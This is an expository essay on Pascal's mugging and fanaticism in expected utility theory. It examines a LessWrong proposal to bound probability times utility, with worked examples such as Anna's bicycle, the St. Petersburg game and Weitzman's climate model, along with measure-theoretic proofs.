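# Bounding Probability Times Utility as a Defence Against Fanatical Decisions

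## Expected utility and the problem of tiny chances of vast value

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. The agent weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. This is fairly uncontroversial for everyday gambles. But if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, the same rule can require an agent to give up something certain and valuable for a chance so slim that most people would never consider it, provided the prize is big enough. Philosophers call this pattern fanaticism, and its best-known illustration is the thought experiment Pascal's mugging. In the discussion thread *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong proposed capping the product of probability and utility as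 one defence.

### Probability, utility and updating

A utility function gives every outcome a real number, with higher numbers going to the outcomes the agent prefers. A probability function gives every event a number between 0 and 1, which is the agent's degree of belief, or credence, that the event happens. If two events exclude each other, the credence that one or the other happens is the sum of the two credences. The theory then equates the worth of an option with its expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) writes as a sum over the option's possible outcomes:

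EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The zero and unit of the utility scale are conventional, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. It is convenient to assign 0 to the outcome in which nothing changes.

Suppose Anna is thinking of buying a second-hand bicycle. Her credence is 0.6 that it is sound, 0.3 that it is worn and 0.1 that its frame is broken. With the price taken into account, a sound bicycle is worth 10 units of utility to her, a worn one 2, and a broken one −20. Buying has an expected utility of 6 + 0.6 − 2 = 4.6, and since not buying is worth 0, she should buy.

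Now the seller rides the bicycle round the yard, and Anna learns that the frame is not broken. Most people who treat beliefs as probabilities hold that she should update by conditionalization, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks down into two steps. She sets her credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then multiplies her remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. Her credence that the bicycle is sound becomes 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, and her credence that it is worn becomes one third, so sound is still twice as likely as worn. The expected utility of buying rises to about 7.33.

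That last figure is also a conditional utility. Let X be everything Anna knew before the ride, and let E be the event that the frame is intact. P(E|X), the probability of E given X, is 0.9. U(E|X), the expected utility of the world given E and X, is 7.33. Multiplying them gives 6.6, which is what the sound and the worn bicycle together added to the original sum. P(E|X) × U(E|X) is therefore E's contribution to expected utility, and adding the −2 from the broken frame gives the original total of 4.6.

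### Bostrom's mugger

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name "Pascal's Mugging" in a 2007 blog post of that title, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an astronomical number of people. Philosophers more often discuss the dialogue in Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), which replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet anyway and offers to bring back double its value the next day. Pascal declines, and then declines ten times the value. The mugger then asks how likely Pascal thinks it is that he will keep his promise. Pascal says "1 in a 1,000", and the mugger offers 2,000 times the value.

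Pascal has a good answer to this. The wallet holds 10 livres, and the 1-in-1,000 chance applied to a return of 100 livres. It is much less likely that a man in an alley will turn up with 20,000. At this stage Pascal's credence falls as the promise grows, and the mugger fails to persuade him.

So the mugger changes the currency. He claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite amount of utility by magic, and he asks for the probability that he has these powers and will use them to deliver on *any* promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. He has already admitted that his utility is unbounded and proportional to happy days of life, so that 2,000 days are twice as good as 1,000. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day, which the two men agree to call 1 util. An offer of 10 quadrillion days would make the deal exactly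 fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, or 10¹⁸, and the promise is now worth

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 utils

in expectation, against a price of 1. Pascal finds no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

A smaller credence would not have protected Pascal, provided it was fixed and above zero. If his credence is q and the mugger promises N utils, the deal has an expected surplus of qN − 1, which is positive whenever N exceeds 1/q. Had Pascal answered 10⁻³⁰, the mugger would have needed to promise 10³² happy days to reach the same 100 expected utils, and that is as easy to promise as 10¹⁸.

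One contributor to the *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* thread recommends that Pascal give zero credence to the mugger's powers. This has a serious drawback, because conditionalization multiplies credences, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Pascal would have to go on giving the mugger's powers zero credence even if the mugger turned the Seine to wine in front of him.

Pascal can still deny that his credence stays fixed as the promised reward grows, as he did successfully when the offers were in livres. To turn down every offer, his credence that he will receive N utils must never exceed 1/N. Contributors to the same thread disagreed about whether he is entitled to that. Some thought that he states his credence before he hears the promise and then neglects to revise it. One of them pointed out that an "any promise" credence covers card tricks as well as quadrillions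 of years of life, which are not equally believable. The original poster replied that the same magic would produce the small reward and the large one, so the size of the reward tells Pascal little. I think the theory alone cannot settle this, because conditionalization is a rule for revising credences, not for choosing the initial ones. Yudkowsky's original worry was that a natural way of choosing them gives the wrong answer. If hypotheses lose credence according to how long they take to describe, a short description can name a number so large that the loss of credence does not keep up with it. His own example, 3↑↑↑↑3, takes only a handful of symbols. Even 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it.

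### Fanaticism

The mugger exploits the fanaticism of Pascal's preferences. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Kosonen defines fanaticism in terms of utility, as the claim that for any probability p above zero and any finite utility u, there is some finite utility U large enough that a chance p of U, and otherwise nothing, is better than u for certain.

An agent that maximises expected utility, and whose utility has no upper limit, has to accept this. The proof takes three lines:

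1. The sure thing has expected utility u, and the gamble has expected utility pU + (1 − p) × 0 = pU.
2. Because no finite number is at least as large as every utility, some outcome has a utility U greater than u/p.
3. For that outcome pU > u, so the agent prefers the gamble.

The economist Robert Aumann used the same fact to argue against unbounded utility. According to the paraphrase in *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*, if utility were unbounded, then however unlikely an operation was to succeed, some prize for success would make it preferable to a long and happy life, even though the patient would die if it failed.

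Fanaticism also requires utility to have no upper limit. Suppose no outcome has a utility above some number B. Take any sure utility u between 0 and B, and let the probability p be smaller than u/B. Then pU is less than u for every possible utility U, so fanaticism is false. For an expected utility maximiser, fanaticism is therefore equivalent to utility having no upper limit.

Fanaticism is often defined in terms of value, such as the number of happy lives, rather than utility. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it this way and notes that an agent may value lives without limit while its utility, as a function of that value, levels off. Such an agent maximises expected utility without being fanatical.

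The definition also applies to prospects, which are options described by their outcomes and probabilities, and it stipulates that the probability is p. It does not address whether an agent with sensible beliefs would ever believe it faced such a prospect. Someone could have fanatical preferences and never act on them, because they believe enormous rewards are always too improbable to be worth giving up a wallet for.

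### The St. Petersburg game

In Pascal's alley every quantity was finite. An older puzzle, which Nicolaus Bernoulli raised in a letter of 1713, produces an infinite expectation out of finite prizes. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. In the modern version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes, the player receives 2ⁿ units of utility if the first heads comes on toss n. The probability of that is 2⁻ⁿ, so each possible outcome contributes 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1, and the expected utility is

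½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which grows past every finite number. An expected utility maximiser should pay any finite price for a single game, although three times out of four the player wins no more than 4.

Bernoulli's contemporaries discussed the St. Petersburg game with prizes in money. Extra money is worth less to the rich than to the poor, and if its value declines fast enough as wealth grows, the game's expected utility is finite. This reply fails when the prizes are in utility, because the utility scale already includes any such decline. Objecting that no casino could deliver the prizes doesn't help unless we are certain of it, since any positive credence that one could, multiplied by an infinite expectation, is infinite.

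### Three separate troubles

Discussions of Pascal's mugging tend to run together complaints that have different causes and may need different cures.

Expected utility cannot rank options that plainly differ when their expectations are infinite or undefined. As *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) observes, a one-half chance of playing the St. Petersburg game has the same infinite expectation as the game itself, and so does the game with all its utilities doubled. The Pasadena game is worse because it has no expected utility. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even, which gives the series 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + … for the expectation. Added in that order, the terms come to about 0.69, but reordering them can produce half that sum or any other number, and nothing in the description of the game favours one order over another. Neither problem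 can occur if utility is integrable, meaning that its *absolute value* has a finite expectation.

Remote chances can also determine a choice when all the expectations are finite. Kosonen compares a charity that saves one life for certain with a charity that has a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ lives. The second saves ten lives in expectation, so a maximiser who counts lives equally must prefer it, and will almost certainly let one person die without saving anyone else. The same problem arises in a St. Petersburg game that the casino ends after 1,000 tosses. Its expected value is exactly 1,000, so the maximiser will pay 999 to play, with about one chance in 512 of getting the stake back.

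Solving the problems with infinite gambles can leave the problem of tiny chances of vast value unsolved. Wilkinson discusses a proposal by the philosopher Nicholas Smith to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. On Smith's preferred reading, the threshold for a gamble with finitely many outcomes is always lower than the probability of its least likely outcome, so none of its outcomes are ignored. The proposal therefore resolves the St. Petersburg and Pasadena games but does not change the choice between the two charities.

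Remote chances can also dominate a decision when nobody makes an offer. "Why wait for the mugger", asks the LessWrong contributor who proposed the cap on probability times utility. The next person Pascal meets might bestow the blessing unasked or punish him for paying, and the next rock might be a powerful alien with its own requirements. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) brings back a mugger who, instead of claiming magical powers, relies on realistic credences about the minute chance that an everyday act will alter humanity's long-term future.

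Exploitation requires a second party who chooses the size of the offer. The terms of Kosonen's charity are fixed. If its chance of success were a hundred times smaller, it would save a tenth of a life in expectation, and the maximiser would turn it down. A mugger could offset the same drop in probability by promising a larger payoff. He and others could also make such offers repeatedly. If Pascal pays a million muggers at a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ each, the probability that at least one keeps his word is at most one in ten billion.

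Branwen (2009), in *Notes on Pascal's mugging*, reports the common view that an agent who can be mugged this way is a "money pump" and hence irrational. This uses the term a little loosely, because a money pump in the strict sense is certain to leave its victim worse off, whereas Pascal judged each payment well worth making. That judgement also makes it hard to talk him out of the next payment. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend tries to do so by asking him to allow for mistakes about his true expected utilities, and the two consider how far this would help him plan against future muggings.

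The mugger relies on Pascal's willingness to act on remote chances, but Pascal can refuse the mugger without losing that willingness. He will keep his wallet if his credence in a promise of N utils is always below 1/N. But if he is offered Kosonen's two charities at the stated odds, he will still choose the one that almost certainly saves nobody.

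## The proposal to bound probability times utility

Pascal could keep his credence in a promise of N utils below 1/N, but that rule would apply only to promises. The LessWrong contributor who proposed the cap on probability times utility thought promises were a small part of the problem.

### The Anti-Mugging Axiom

When the mugger speaks, he draws Pascal's attention to the hypothesis that he will grant an enormous blessing in return for the wallet. The contributor argued that he must also draw attention to other unlikely hypotheses, such as that he is an evil tempter and paying him is the mistake. The speech doesn't seem to raise the probability of any of these hypotheses enough to make Pascal's situation very different from what it was a minute earlier. The contributor concluded that anyone vulnerable to the mugger has "already been mugged" by their own decision theory.

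The remedy therefore has to cover everything the agent believes, whether or not anyone has mentioned it. The contributor called it the Anti-Mugging Axiom: for every state of knowledge X, the product P(E|X) × U(E|X) "is bounded over all events E". A plainer name for the condition is the *product bound*. With the quantifiers written out in order, it is:

for every X there is a finite number B such that, for every E, |P(E|X) × U(E|X)| ≤ B

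The contributor chose that order deliberately. B comes after X, so each state of knowledge can have its own limit, and there is no limit on how much probability-weighted utility the agent may one day discover. If Pascal got excellent evidence for the Operator's powers, his limit could rise to accommodate them. A *uniform bound*, with the same B for every state of knowledge, would not allow this. B also comes before E, so within a single state of knowledge the same limit applies to all events. If B could vary with E as well, the condition would be empty, because any event with finite utility meets some limit.

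The axiom leaves most of the usual theory unchanged. Pascal still maximises expected utility, and utility can still be unbounded. He can also give the Operator's powers some credence above zero, so a miracle could persuade him. But he cannot hold a combination of beliefs on which more and more extravagant possibilities add more and more to his expected utility without limit.

It also seems right to place the condition on credences and utilities jointly. Pascal's credences would be harmless in someone who stopped caring after a million happy days, and his utilities would be harmless in someone whose credences fell quickly enough as the stakes rose. The mugger needs the combination. (The contributor later preferred the word "principle" to "axiom", on the ground that a sound decision theory should yield the condition as a theorem.)

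This brief statement leaves some details open. It makes sense to bound the product both above and below, because the contributor was equally worried about a stranger who inflicts unbounded harm on those who pay. The utility of the world depends on what the agent does, so the simplest reading takes each option separately, with P and U as the agent's credences and utilities supposing it chooses that option. An event of probability zero has no conditional utility, and its product counts as zero.

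### Probability times utility as a measure

The axiom is easier to assess using measure theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with quantities such as length, mass and probability. A measure assigns numbers to sets, and the number for a whole set is the sum of the numbers for its non-overlapping parts.

Write u for the utility of a single outcome, and E∩X for the event that E and X both happen. Two definitions are needed:

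P(E|X) = P(E∩X) / P(X)

U(E|X) = (1 / P(E∩X)) × ∫ u dP, taken over E∩X

The integral sign stands for a weighted sum: take each outcome in E∩X, multiply its utility by its probability, and add the results. With finitely many outcomes this is ordinary addition. Multiplying the two lines cancels P(E∩X) and leaves

P(E|X) × U(E|X) = (1 / P(X)) × ∫ u dP, taken over E∩X

The right-hand side defines V(E), where V is the *value measure* for the state of knowledge X. Like probability, V adds up over mutually exclusive events, but it can also be negative, which makes it a signed measure. For the event that covers all possibilities, V is the expected utility.

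The example of Anna's second-hand bicycle is small enough to check by hand. Before the seller's demonstration, there are three possible outcomes if she buys it, and therefore eight events.

| Event | Probability | Conditional utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Sound | 0.6 | 10 | 6 |
| Worn | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Broken | 0.1 | −20 | −2 |
| Sound or worn | 0.9 | 7.33 | 6.6 |
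| Sound or broken | 0.7 | 5.71 | 4 |
| Worn or broken | 0.4 | −3.5 | −1.4 |
| Any of the three | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The highest product is 6.6, for the event that contains every gain and no loss. The lowest is −2, for the event that contains every loss and no gain. Anna's smallest possible limit is therefore 6.6, which is larger than the 4.6 she expects from buying.

### When a limit exists

The same pattern holds however many outcomes there are. Split utility into a positive part, which equals u for gains and 0 otherwise, and a negative part, which equals the size of the loss for losses and 0 otherwise. Let *a* be the expected positive part given X, and *b* the expected negative part. The expected absolute value of utility is a + b, so utility is integrable given X exactly when that sum is finite. Two things then follow from standard measure theory:

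- The product bound holds at X if and only if utility is integrable given X.
- When it holds, the smallest limit is the larger of a and b.

Suppose first that a and b are both finite.

1. Let G be the event that utility is zero or more, and L the event that it is negative. Any event E divides into the part inside G and the part inside L, and V(E) is the sum of the values of the two parts.
2. The part inside G collects some of the gains and none of the losses, so its value lies between 0 and a. The part inside L has a value between −b and 0.
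3. V(E) therefore lies between −b and a, and its absolute value never exceeds the larger of the two.
4. No smaller limit would do, because V(G) = a and V(L) = −b.

If a is infinite, the event G has an infinite product, which breaks the bound. The bound would fail even if it applied only to events with finite utility. The event that utility lies between 0 and n has a conditional utility of at most n, so its product is finite. As n grows, these events come to include all the gains, and by the monotone convergence theorem their products rise towards a, so they eventually exceed any finite B. The same argument applies to losses if b is infinite.

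In his textbook on real analysis, Bass (2011) uses this split to divide the line into the set where an integrable function is at least zero and the set where it is negative. He notes that the points where the function equals zero can go on either side. Here, those points are the outcomes with zero utility, which add nothing to V. The general result is the Hahn decomposition theorem, which, as stated in nLab's *Hahn decomposition theorem* (2024), covers any countably additive function that gives every event a real number. "Countably additive" means that when events exclude each other, the function's value for their union is the sum of its values for each event, even if the sequence of events is infinite. Every such function has a split of this kind and is bounded.

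Under countable additivity, if the products for different events grow without limit, then some event has an infinite product. An agent therefore cannot violate the bound while giving every event a finite product, and only G and L need to be checked. At any one state of knowledge, the axiom requires only that expected gains and expected losses both be finite.

That is still enough to rule out infinite and undefined expectations, but it doesn't keep the limit close to the expected utility, a − b. If expected gains are 1,000,000 utils and expected losses are 999,999, the option's expected utility is 1 util, but the smallest limit is 1,000,000.

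The size of the limit also depends on the zero point of the utility scale. Adding a constant k to every utility adds k × P(E|X) to the product, so it can move the limit by at most the absolute value of k. If Anna added 20 units to all three utilities, so that the broken bicycle had a utility of 0, her smallest limit would rise from 6.6 to 24.6, but her preferences would stay the same. Changing the unit multiplies the limit. Whether an agent has a limit therefore doesn't depend on the choice of scale, but the size of that limit does.

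Utility need not be bounded for any of this to hold. Take a coin that lands heads three times out of four, and let the prize be 2ⁿ utils if the first heads comes on toss n. The probability of that is 3/4ⁿ, so the prize for toss n contributes 3/2ⁿ, and the expected utility is

1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 3

The prizes have no upper limit, there are no losses, and no event has a product of probability and utility above 3. The contributor's hope of keeping unbounded utility without letting remote possibilities dominate is therefore at least consistent.

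### Single payoffs and all events

The bound applies to "all events", which is easy to miss because discussions of mugging usually consider one hypothesis at a time, such as that a particular man has certain powers and will grant a certain reward. A limit on single payoffs would be much weaker, as the St. Petersburg game shows most clearly. Every prize in that game has a probability times utility of exactly 1, so the game would satisfy a limit of 1 on single payoffs.

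But "the first heads comes by toss n" is an event too. It has a probability of 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, and because its n payoffs exclude each other, its product is

1 + 1 + … + 1 = n

The product is 10 when n = 10 and 1,000 when n = 1,000, and no finite B is large enough for every n. The bound rules out the game only because unions of payoffs count as events.

Improbable payoffs can exceed the limit on their own. The event that the first heads comes somewhere between toss 101 and toss 200 has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and its probability times utility is 100. The contributor had in mind this sort of possibility, which nobody would notice in ordinary life but which outweighs almost everything else in the calculation.

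In the Pasadena game, where odd tosses bring gains and even tosses bring losses, the single payoffs seem even less of a problem, because their probability times utility shrinks towards zero. The gains nevertheless add up to 1 + ⅓ + ⅕ + …, which grows past every finite number, though so slowly that it takes about 3,100 terms to reach 5. The losses also grow without limit. Checking the payoffs one by one would therefore find nothing wrong, and the whole game has no expected utility to compare with a limit. The events that break the bound combine many of the payoffs, but not all of them, as "the first heads comes on an odd toss" does.

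Unions also matter for muggers. Suppose Pascal's credence in a promise of N utils is 1/N², so a promise of a million utils contributes only a millionth of a util to expected utility. The mugger could instead make a thousand separate promises of 1,000 utils each. Pascal gives each of these a credence of one in a million, so each contributes a thousandth of a util. Together they contribute 1 util, a million times as much as the single large promise. The event that the mugger keeps at least one of them has a probability times utility of 1, and a limit on all events applies to that event too.

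### Two stronger versions

More than two years after the original comment, a reader complained that the axiom doesn't fix how large the limit may be. Two stronger versions followed in the thread. Both concern events with very high conditional utility, and both require the contribution of such events to fade away:

- **The vanishing version.** For any sequence of events whose conditional utilities tend to infinity, the products tend to zero.
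- **The threshold version.** For every ε above zero there is a number c such that every event with a conditional utility above c has a product below ε.

The thread describes the threshold version as "uniform" and perhaps stronger than the vanishing version. It is uniform over events but not over states of knowledge, so it differs from the uniform bound. It is also equivalent to the vanishing version. If the threshold version holds, then for every ε, any sequence of events whose utilities tend to infinity eventually stays above the corresponding c, where the products are below ε. The products therefore tend to zero. If the threshold version fails, then for some ε there is, for every whole number n, an event with a conditional utility above n and a product of at least ε. Those events form a sequence whose utilities tend to infinity but whose products do not tend to zero, so the vanishing version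 also fails.

More surprisingly, neither version is stronger than the original axiom when applied to gains. Both hold if and only if a, the expected positive part of utility, is finite.

Suppose the threshold version holds, and take the c that goes with ε = 1. For any M above c, the event that utility lies between c and M has a conditional utility above c, so its probability times its conditional utility is below 1. As M goes to infinity, it follows by the monotone convergence theorem that all the gains above c together contribute at most 1. The gains up to c contribute at most c, because their total probability is at most 1. So a is at most c + 1.

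In the other direction, suppose that a is finite, and choose any ε.

1. Outcomes with utility above K contribute less and less in total as K rises. Choose K so that they contribute less than ε/2.
2. Let E be an event with a conditional utility above c. Its product is at most a, so its probability is below a/c.
3. The outcomes in E with utility up to K contribute at most K × a/c. The other outcomes in E contribute less than ε/2.
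4. With c = 2Ka/ε, the first of these amounts is at most ε/2, and the product of E is below ε.

The coin that favours heads shows how such a threshold works. The probability that the first heads comes after toss 10 is about one in a million. The conditional utility of that event is 3,072, so the product is about 0.003. Every event in that game with a higher conditional utility has a smaller product.

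The equivalence holds only for gains, because neither later version covers utilities that tend to minus infinity. In a reversed St. Petersburg game, the player loses 2ⁿ instead of winning it. No event has a positive utility, so both later versions hold trivially, but the original axiom fails. The omission is presumably an oversight, given the contributor's worry about unbounded harm, and adding a matching condition on losses fixes it.

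Step 1 of these proofs depends on countable additivity. An agent whose values add up only over finitely many events at a time could give the event "utility is above K" a product of at least 1 for every K, however improbable the event became, and still keep all its products below some limit. This agent would satisfy the original axiom but violate both later versions.

Readers of the thread found the new versions hard to interpret. One asked what the vanishing version implies for the early members of a sequence that begins with a pleasant walk and a mediocre book and only later reaches vast rewards. It implies nothing about them, because whether a sequence tends to zero depends only on how it behaves in the long run. The same reader pointed out that the threshold c might be astronomically large, in which case the version wouldn't help against any offer below it. In the St. Petersburg game that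 ends after 1,000 tosses, the top prize of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ utils has a probability times utility of 1. To keep products below 1, the threshold has to be at least as high as that prize, which is a 302-digit number. The stronger versions guarantee that a threshold exists but don't specify its size, just as the original doesn't specify the size of its limit.

The bounds accomplish more if the agent has infinitely many options. Another contributor to the thread imagines "Pascal's Reformed Mugger", who wants nothing in return and offers, once only, whatever amount of utility Pascal asks for. If Pascal's credence that he would receive N utils if he asked for them stays fixed as N grows, every request is worse than some larger one, so no request is best. A single limit on probability times utility for all the requests doesn't fully solve this. Suppose his credence is (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). The product is then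 1 − 1/N, which stays below 1 but keeps rising with N, so he should still ask for more.

This does not contradict the equivalence, which concerns the events within one option, because each request is a separate option with its own probabilities and a finite expected utility. But if the vanishing version applies to all the requests together, the products must eventually fall towards zero. Only finitely many requests can then be worth at least as much as a request for 2 utils, and one of those is the best.

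## Why the bound changes with the evidence

The product bound gives each state of knowledge its own limit, but nothing so far rules out an agent that has a limit today and learns something tomorrow that removes it. For example, Pascal's expected gains might be finite before a miracle and infinite after it. Because the axiom applies to every state of knowledge, Pascal would violate it after one such miracle.

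### A limit for every state of knowledge

This cannot happen to an agent whose utility is integrable at the outset, provided the evidence had a probability above zero. Write E|u| for the expected absolute value of utility before any evidence (this E stands for expectation, not for an event). If E|u| is finite, then for every X of positive probability and every event E,

|P(E|X) × U(E|X)| ≤ E|u| / P(X)

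The proof starts from the formula for the value measure.

1. The product of P(E|X) and U(E|X) equals 1/P(X) times the integral of u over E∩X.
2. Replacing u with its absolute value cannot reduce the size of this integral, because losses no longer cancel gains.
3. Extending the integral from E∩X to all outcomes cannot reduce it either, because every added term is zero or more. The integral is now E|u|.

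The right-hand side depends on X but not on the event E, so for each X a single bound holds for every E, as the axiom requires. Integrability at the start therefore guarantees a bound in every later state of knowledge that the agent thought possible.

Dividing by P(X) leaves room for the limit to rise when the evidence is surprising. Take a coin that lands heads two times out of three, and let the prize be 2ⁿ utils if the first heads comes on toss n. The probability of that is 2·3⁻ⁿ, so the expected utility is

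2 × (⅔ + 4/9 + 8/27 + …) = 2 × 2 = 4

There are no losses, so the smallest limit is also 4. Suppose the agent learns that n is at least k, because the first k − 1 tosses were all tails. This evidence had probability 3¹⁻ᵏ. The agent now faces the original game with every prize multiplied by 2ᵏ⁻¹, so its expected utility is 4 × 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ⁺¹.

| Evidence | Its probability | Smallest limit afterwards | E\|u\| / P(X) |
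|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| n is at least 2 | 1 in 3 | 8 | 12 |
| n is at least 5 | 1 in 81 | 64 | 324 |
| n is at least 10 | 1 in 19,683 | 2,048 | 78,732 |
| n is at least 20 | 1 in 1,162,261,467 | 2,097,152 | 4,649,045,868 |

Before the first toss, the event that n is at least 10 contributes about 0.1 utils to the expected utility of 4. After nine tails, the same event has a probability of 1 and contributes 2,048 utils, even though the agent has not changed its values or its method of updating.

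As the last column shows, E|u|/P(X) can be far larger than the smallest limit. Suppose the agent watches 1,000 tosses of a fair coin that has no bearing on anything it cares about. The exact sequence it sees had a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so E|u|/P(X) is larger than E|u| by a factor with 302 digits, but the smallest limit hasn't changed. Detailed evidence is nearly always improbable in this sense, so the formula guarantees that a limit exists but is a poor estimate of its size. It is exact in some cases. If an agent has a 1-in-100 chance of 100 utils and otherwise gets nothing, E|u| is 1, and when the agent learns that it has won, its limit is exactly 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100.

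### The cost of a single limit

An agent could keep the limit from rising by adopting the uniform bound, which uses the same B for every state of knowledge. But utility itself must then be bounded, at least across the outcomes the agent considers possible.

Let B be a uniform bound, and suppose the agent gives positive probability to the event X that utility exceeds some number t. If E is also X, then P(E|X) = 1, and U(E|X) is greater than t because every outcome in X has a utility above t. Their product is therefore greater than t, and B must be at least as large as that product. Since B exceeds every such t, the agent must give zero probability to utilities above B. Conditioning on "utility is below −t" gives the matching result for losses. Conversely, if the agent is certain that utility lies between −B and B, then every conditional utility also lies in that range, and multiplying it by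 a probability keeps it there.

Anyone who wants both unbounded utility and a uniform bound must therefore give zero credence to every outcome better than B. The proposer of the axiom considered this in the *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* thread and rejected it, because there would be "an amount so great that I can never believe it is attainable". Conditionalization cannot raise a credence of zero. If B were a million happy days, Pascal could watch the Operator deliver happiness every day for two thousand years and still be certain that the total would never pass a million.

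Another contributor agreed that such an inability would be very bad, but added that bounded utility functions have the same defect. The second claim seems mistaken, because an agent with bounded utility can come to believe in any number of happy days on ordinary evidence. It values the later days less than Pascal does, but that preference doesn't affect what it can learn.

The uniform bound is so restrictive because it must hold for every possible X. If an agent could receive only one of finitely many bodies of evidence, each with positive probability, the largest value of E|u|/P(X) would work as a bound for all of them, even with unbounded utility. In the coin game, an agent that could learn only whether n is at least 10 would never need a limit above 2,048. The uniform bound conflicts with unbounded utility when the agent could receive evidence of arbitrarily low probability.

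### How often evidence can raise the limit

One reader of the thread objected that the mugger can get round a limit that rises with the evidence by "crafting a state of knowledge X for you". The proposer replied that the objection assumes the mugger has too much power, since a man who could make Pascal believe anything would control Pascal's entire state of mind. Probability theory offers a more exact reply, which concerns the probability the agent should assign to its limit ever becoming large.

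Suppose the agent is about to make an observation whose possible results X₁, X₂, … exclude each other and cover every possibility. Weight the expected absolute utility after each result by the probability of that result, and the total is E|u|, because each outcome's contribution is counted exactly once. Expectations after the evidence therefore average back to the expectation before it. In the coin game, the agent starts with an expectation of 4. The first toss lowers it to 2 with probability ⅔ or raises it to 8 with probability ⅓, and

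⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 8 = 4

High expectations must therefore be rare. Let q be the probability of reaching a state in which expected absolute utility is at least t. Those states alone contribute at least qt to the average, and the others contribute zero or more, so qt is at most E|u|. This is Markov's inequality:

probability of reaching a state where expected absolute utility is at least t ≤ E|u| / t

For t = 2,048 the inequality gives 4/2,048, or 1 in 512. The true probability in the coin game is 1 in 19,683.

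An agent that observes continually has many opportunities to reach such a state, and a separate inequality for each observation would leave the combined risk open. Doob's inequality closes this gap. If Mₙ is the expected absolute utility after the first n observations, then

probability that Mₙ ≥ t for some n ≤ E|u| / t

however long the sequence goes on. To prove it, sort the possible histories by the observation at which Mₙ first reaches t. These groups exclude each other, and within each group expected absolute utility is at least t at the moment of crossing. Together they contribute at least t times their total probability to E|u|, so that total probability is at most E|u|/t. A million observations are no more likely than one to break the inequality.

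These results are about expected absolute utility, which is expected gains plus expected losses. The smallest limit is the larger of expected gains and expected losses, so it can't exceed their sum, and the inequalities apply to it too. But the limit's expected value after new evidence may not equal its current value. If an agent will win or lose 100 utils on a fair coin toss, its expected gains and expected losses are both 50, so its limit is 50. After the toss, its limit is 100 whichever way the coin fell. On average, evidence can at most double the limit.

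The probabilities in Markov's and Doob's inequalities are the agent's own, before it sees the evidence. If its starting credences are badly chosen, its limit may rise much more often than it expected. The inequalities are also weak when E|u| is already very large. If E|u| is 10³⁰, for example, they don't restrict the chance of reaching a limit of 10²⁹. And because they cover all the possible evidence taken together, they don't settle what happens to the limit after one particular improbable speech, such as an offer whose size the mugger chooses.

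### Evidence that never produces a limit

All of this assumes that utility is integrable at the start. If it isn't, some kinds of evidence can still produce a bound. In the St. Petersburg game, learning that the first heads came by toss 10 leaves only ten possible prizes, so the expectation becomes finite. In other cases, no finite amount of data is enough. The economist John Geweke gave the standard example in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001), and Martin Weitzman, also an economist, based a well-known argument about climate change on it.

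CRRA stands for constant relative risk aversion. An agent with this kind of utility function takes the same attitude to gambling a tenth of its consumption whether it is rich or poor. If C is consumption and η is the degree of risk aversion, the function is

u(C) = C¹⁻ᵑ / (1 − η)

for any η other than 1. With η = 2, a common choice, this is −1/C. Consumption of 1 has a utility of −1, half as much has a utility of −2, and a hundredth as much has a utility of −100. Utility never rises above zero but falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so the trouble here is on the side of losses.

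Let C be future consumption, with present consumption set at 1, and suppose Y = ln C follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. If the agent knows μ and s, its expected loss is finite. With η = 2, the expected value of 1/C is e^(−μ + s²/2).

Usually the agent has to estimate s from past data. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) starts with a prior on s proportional to s⁻ᵏ. He argues that this is a natural way to represent ignorance, because a prior for a scale should not depend on the units of measurement, and only priors of this form have that property. The agent then observes n independent values of Y and updates.

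For large s, the probability density of any fixed set of n observations falls like 1/sⁿ, and multiplying by the prior gives a weight that falls like 1/sⁿ⁺ᵏ. The expected loss for a given s grows like e to the power of s²/2, which is faster than any power of s, so averaging over s gives an infinite expected loss. More observations make large values of s less credible, but the expected loss remains infinite for any finite n.

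The agent's forecast for Y shows the same thing. Once the agent has averaged over s, the forecast changes from a normal curve to a Student's t distribution, whose density at a distance y below the mean falls like y⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᵏ⁾. Suppose n + k = 20 and μ = 0. Leaving out a constant factor, the density times the loss is about 5 × 10⁻¹³ at y = 50, about 2,700 at y = 100, and about 7 × 10⁴⁰ at y = 200. For most purposes the forecast would look like an ordinary bell curve, but the infinite expectation comes from outcomes where consumption falls below one part in 10⁴³ of its present level.

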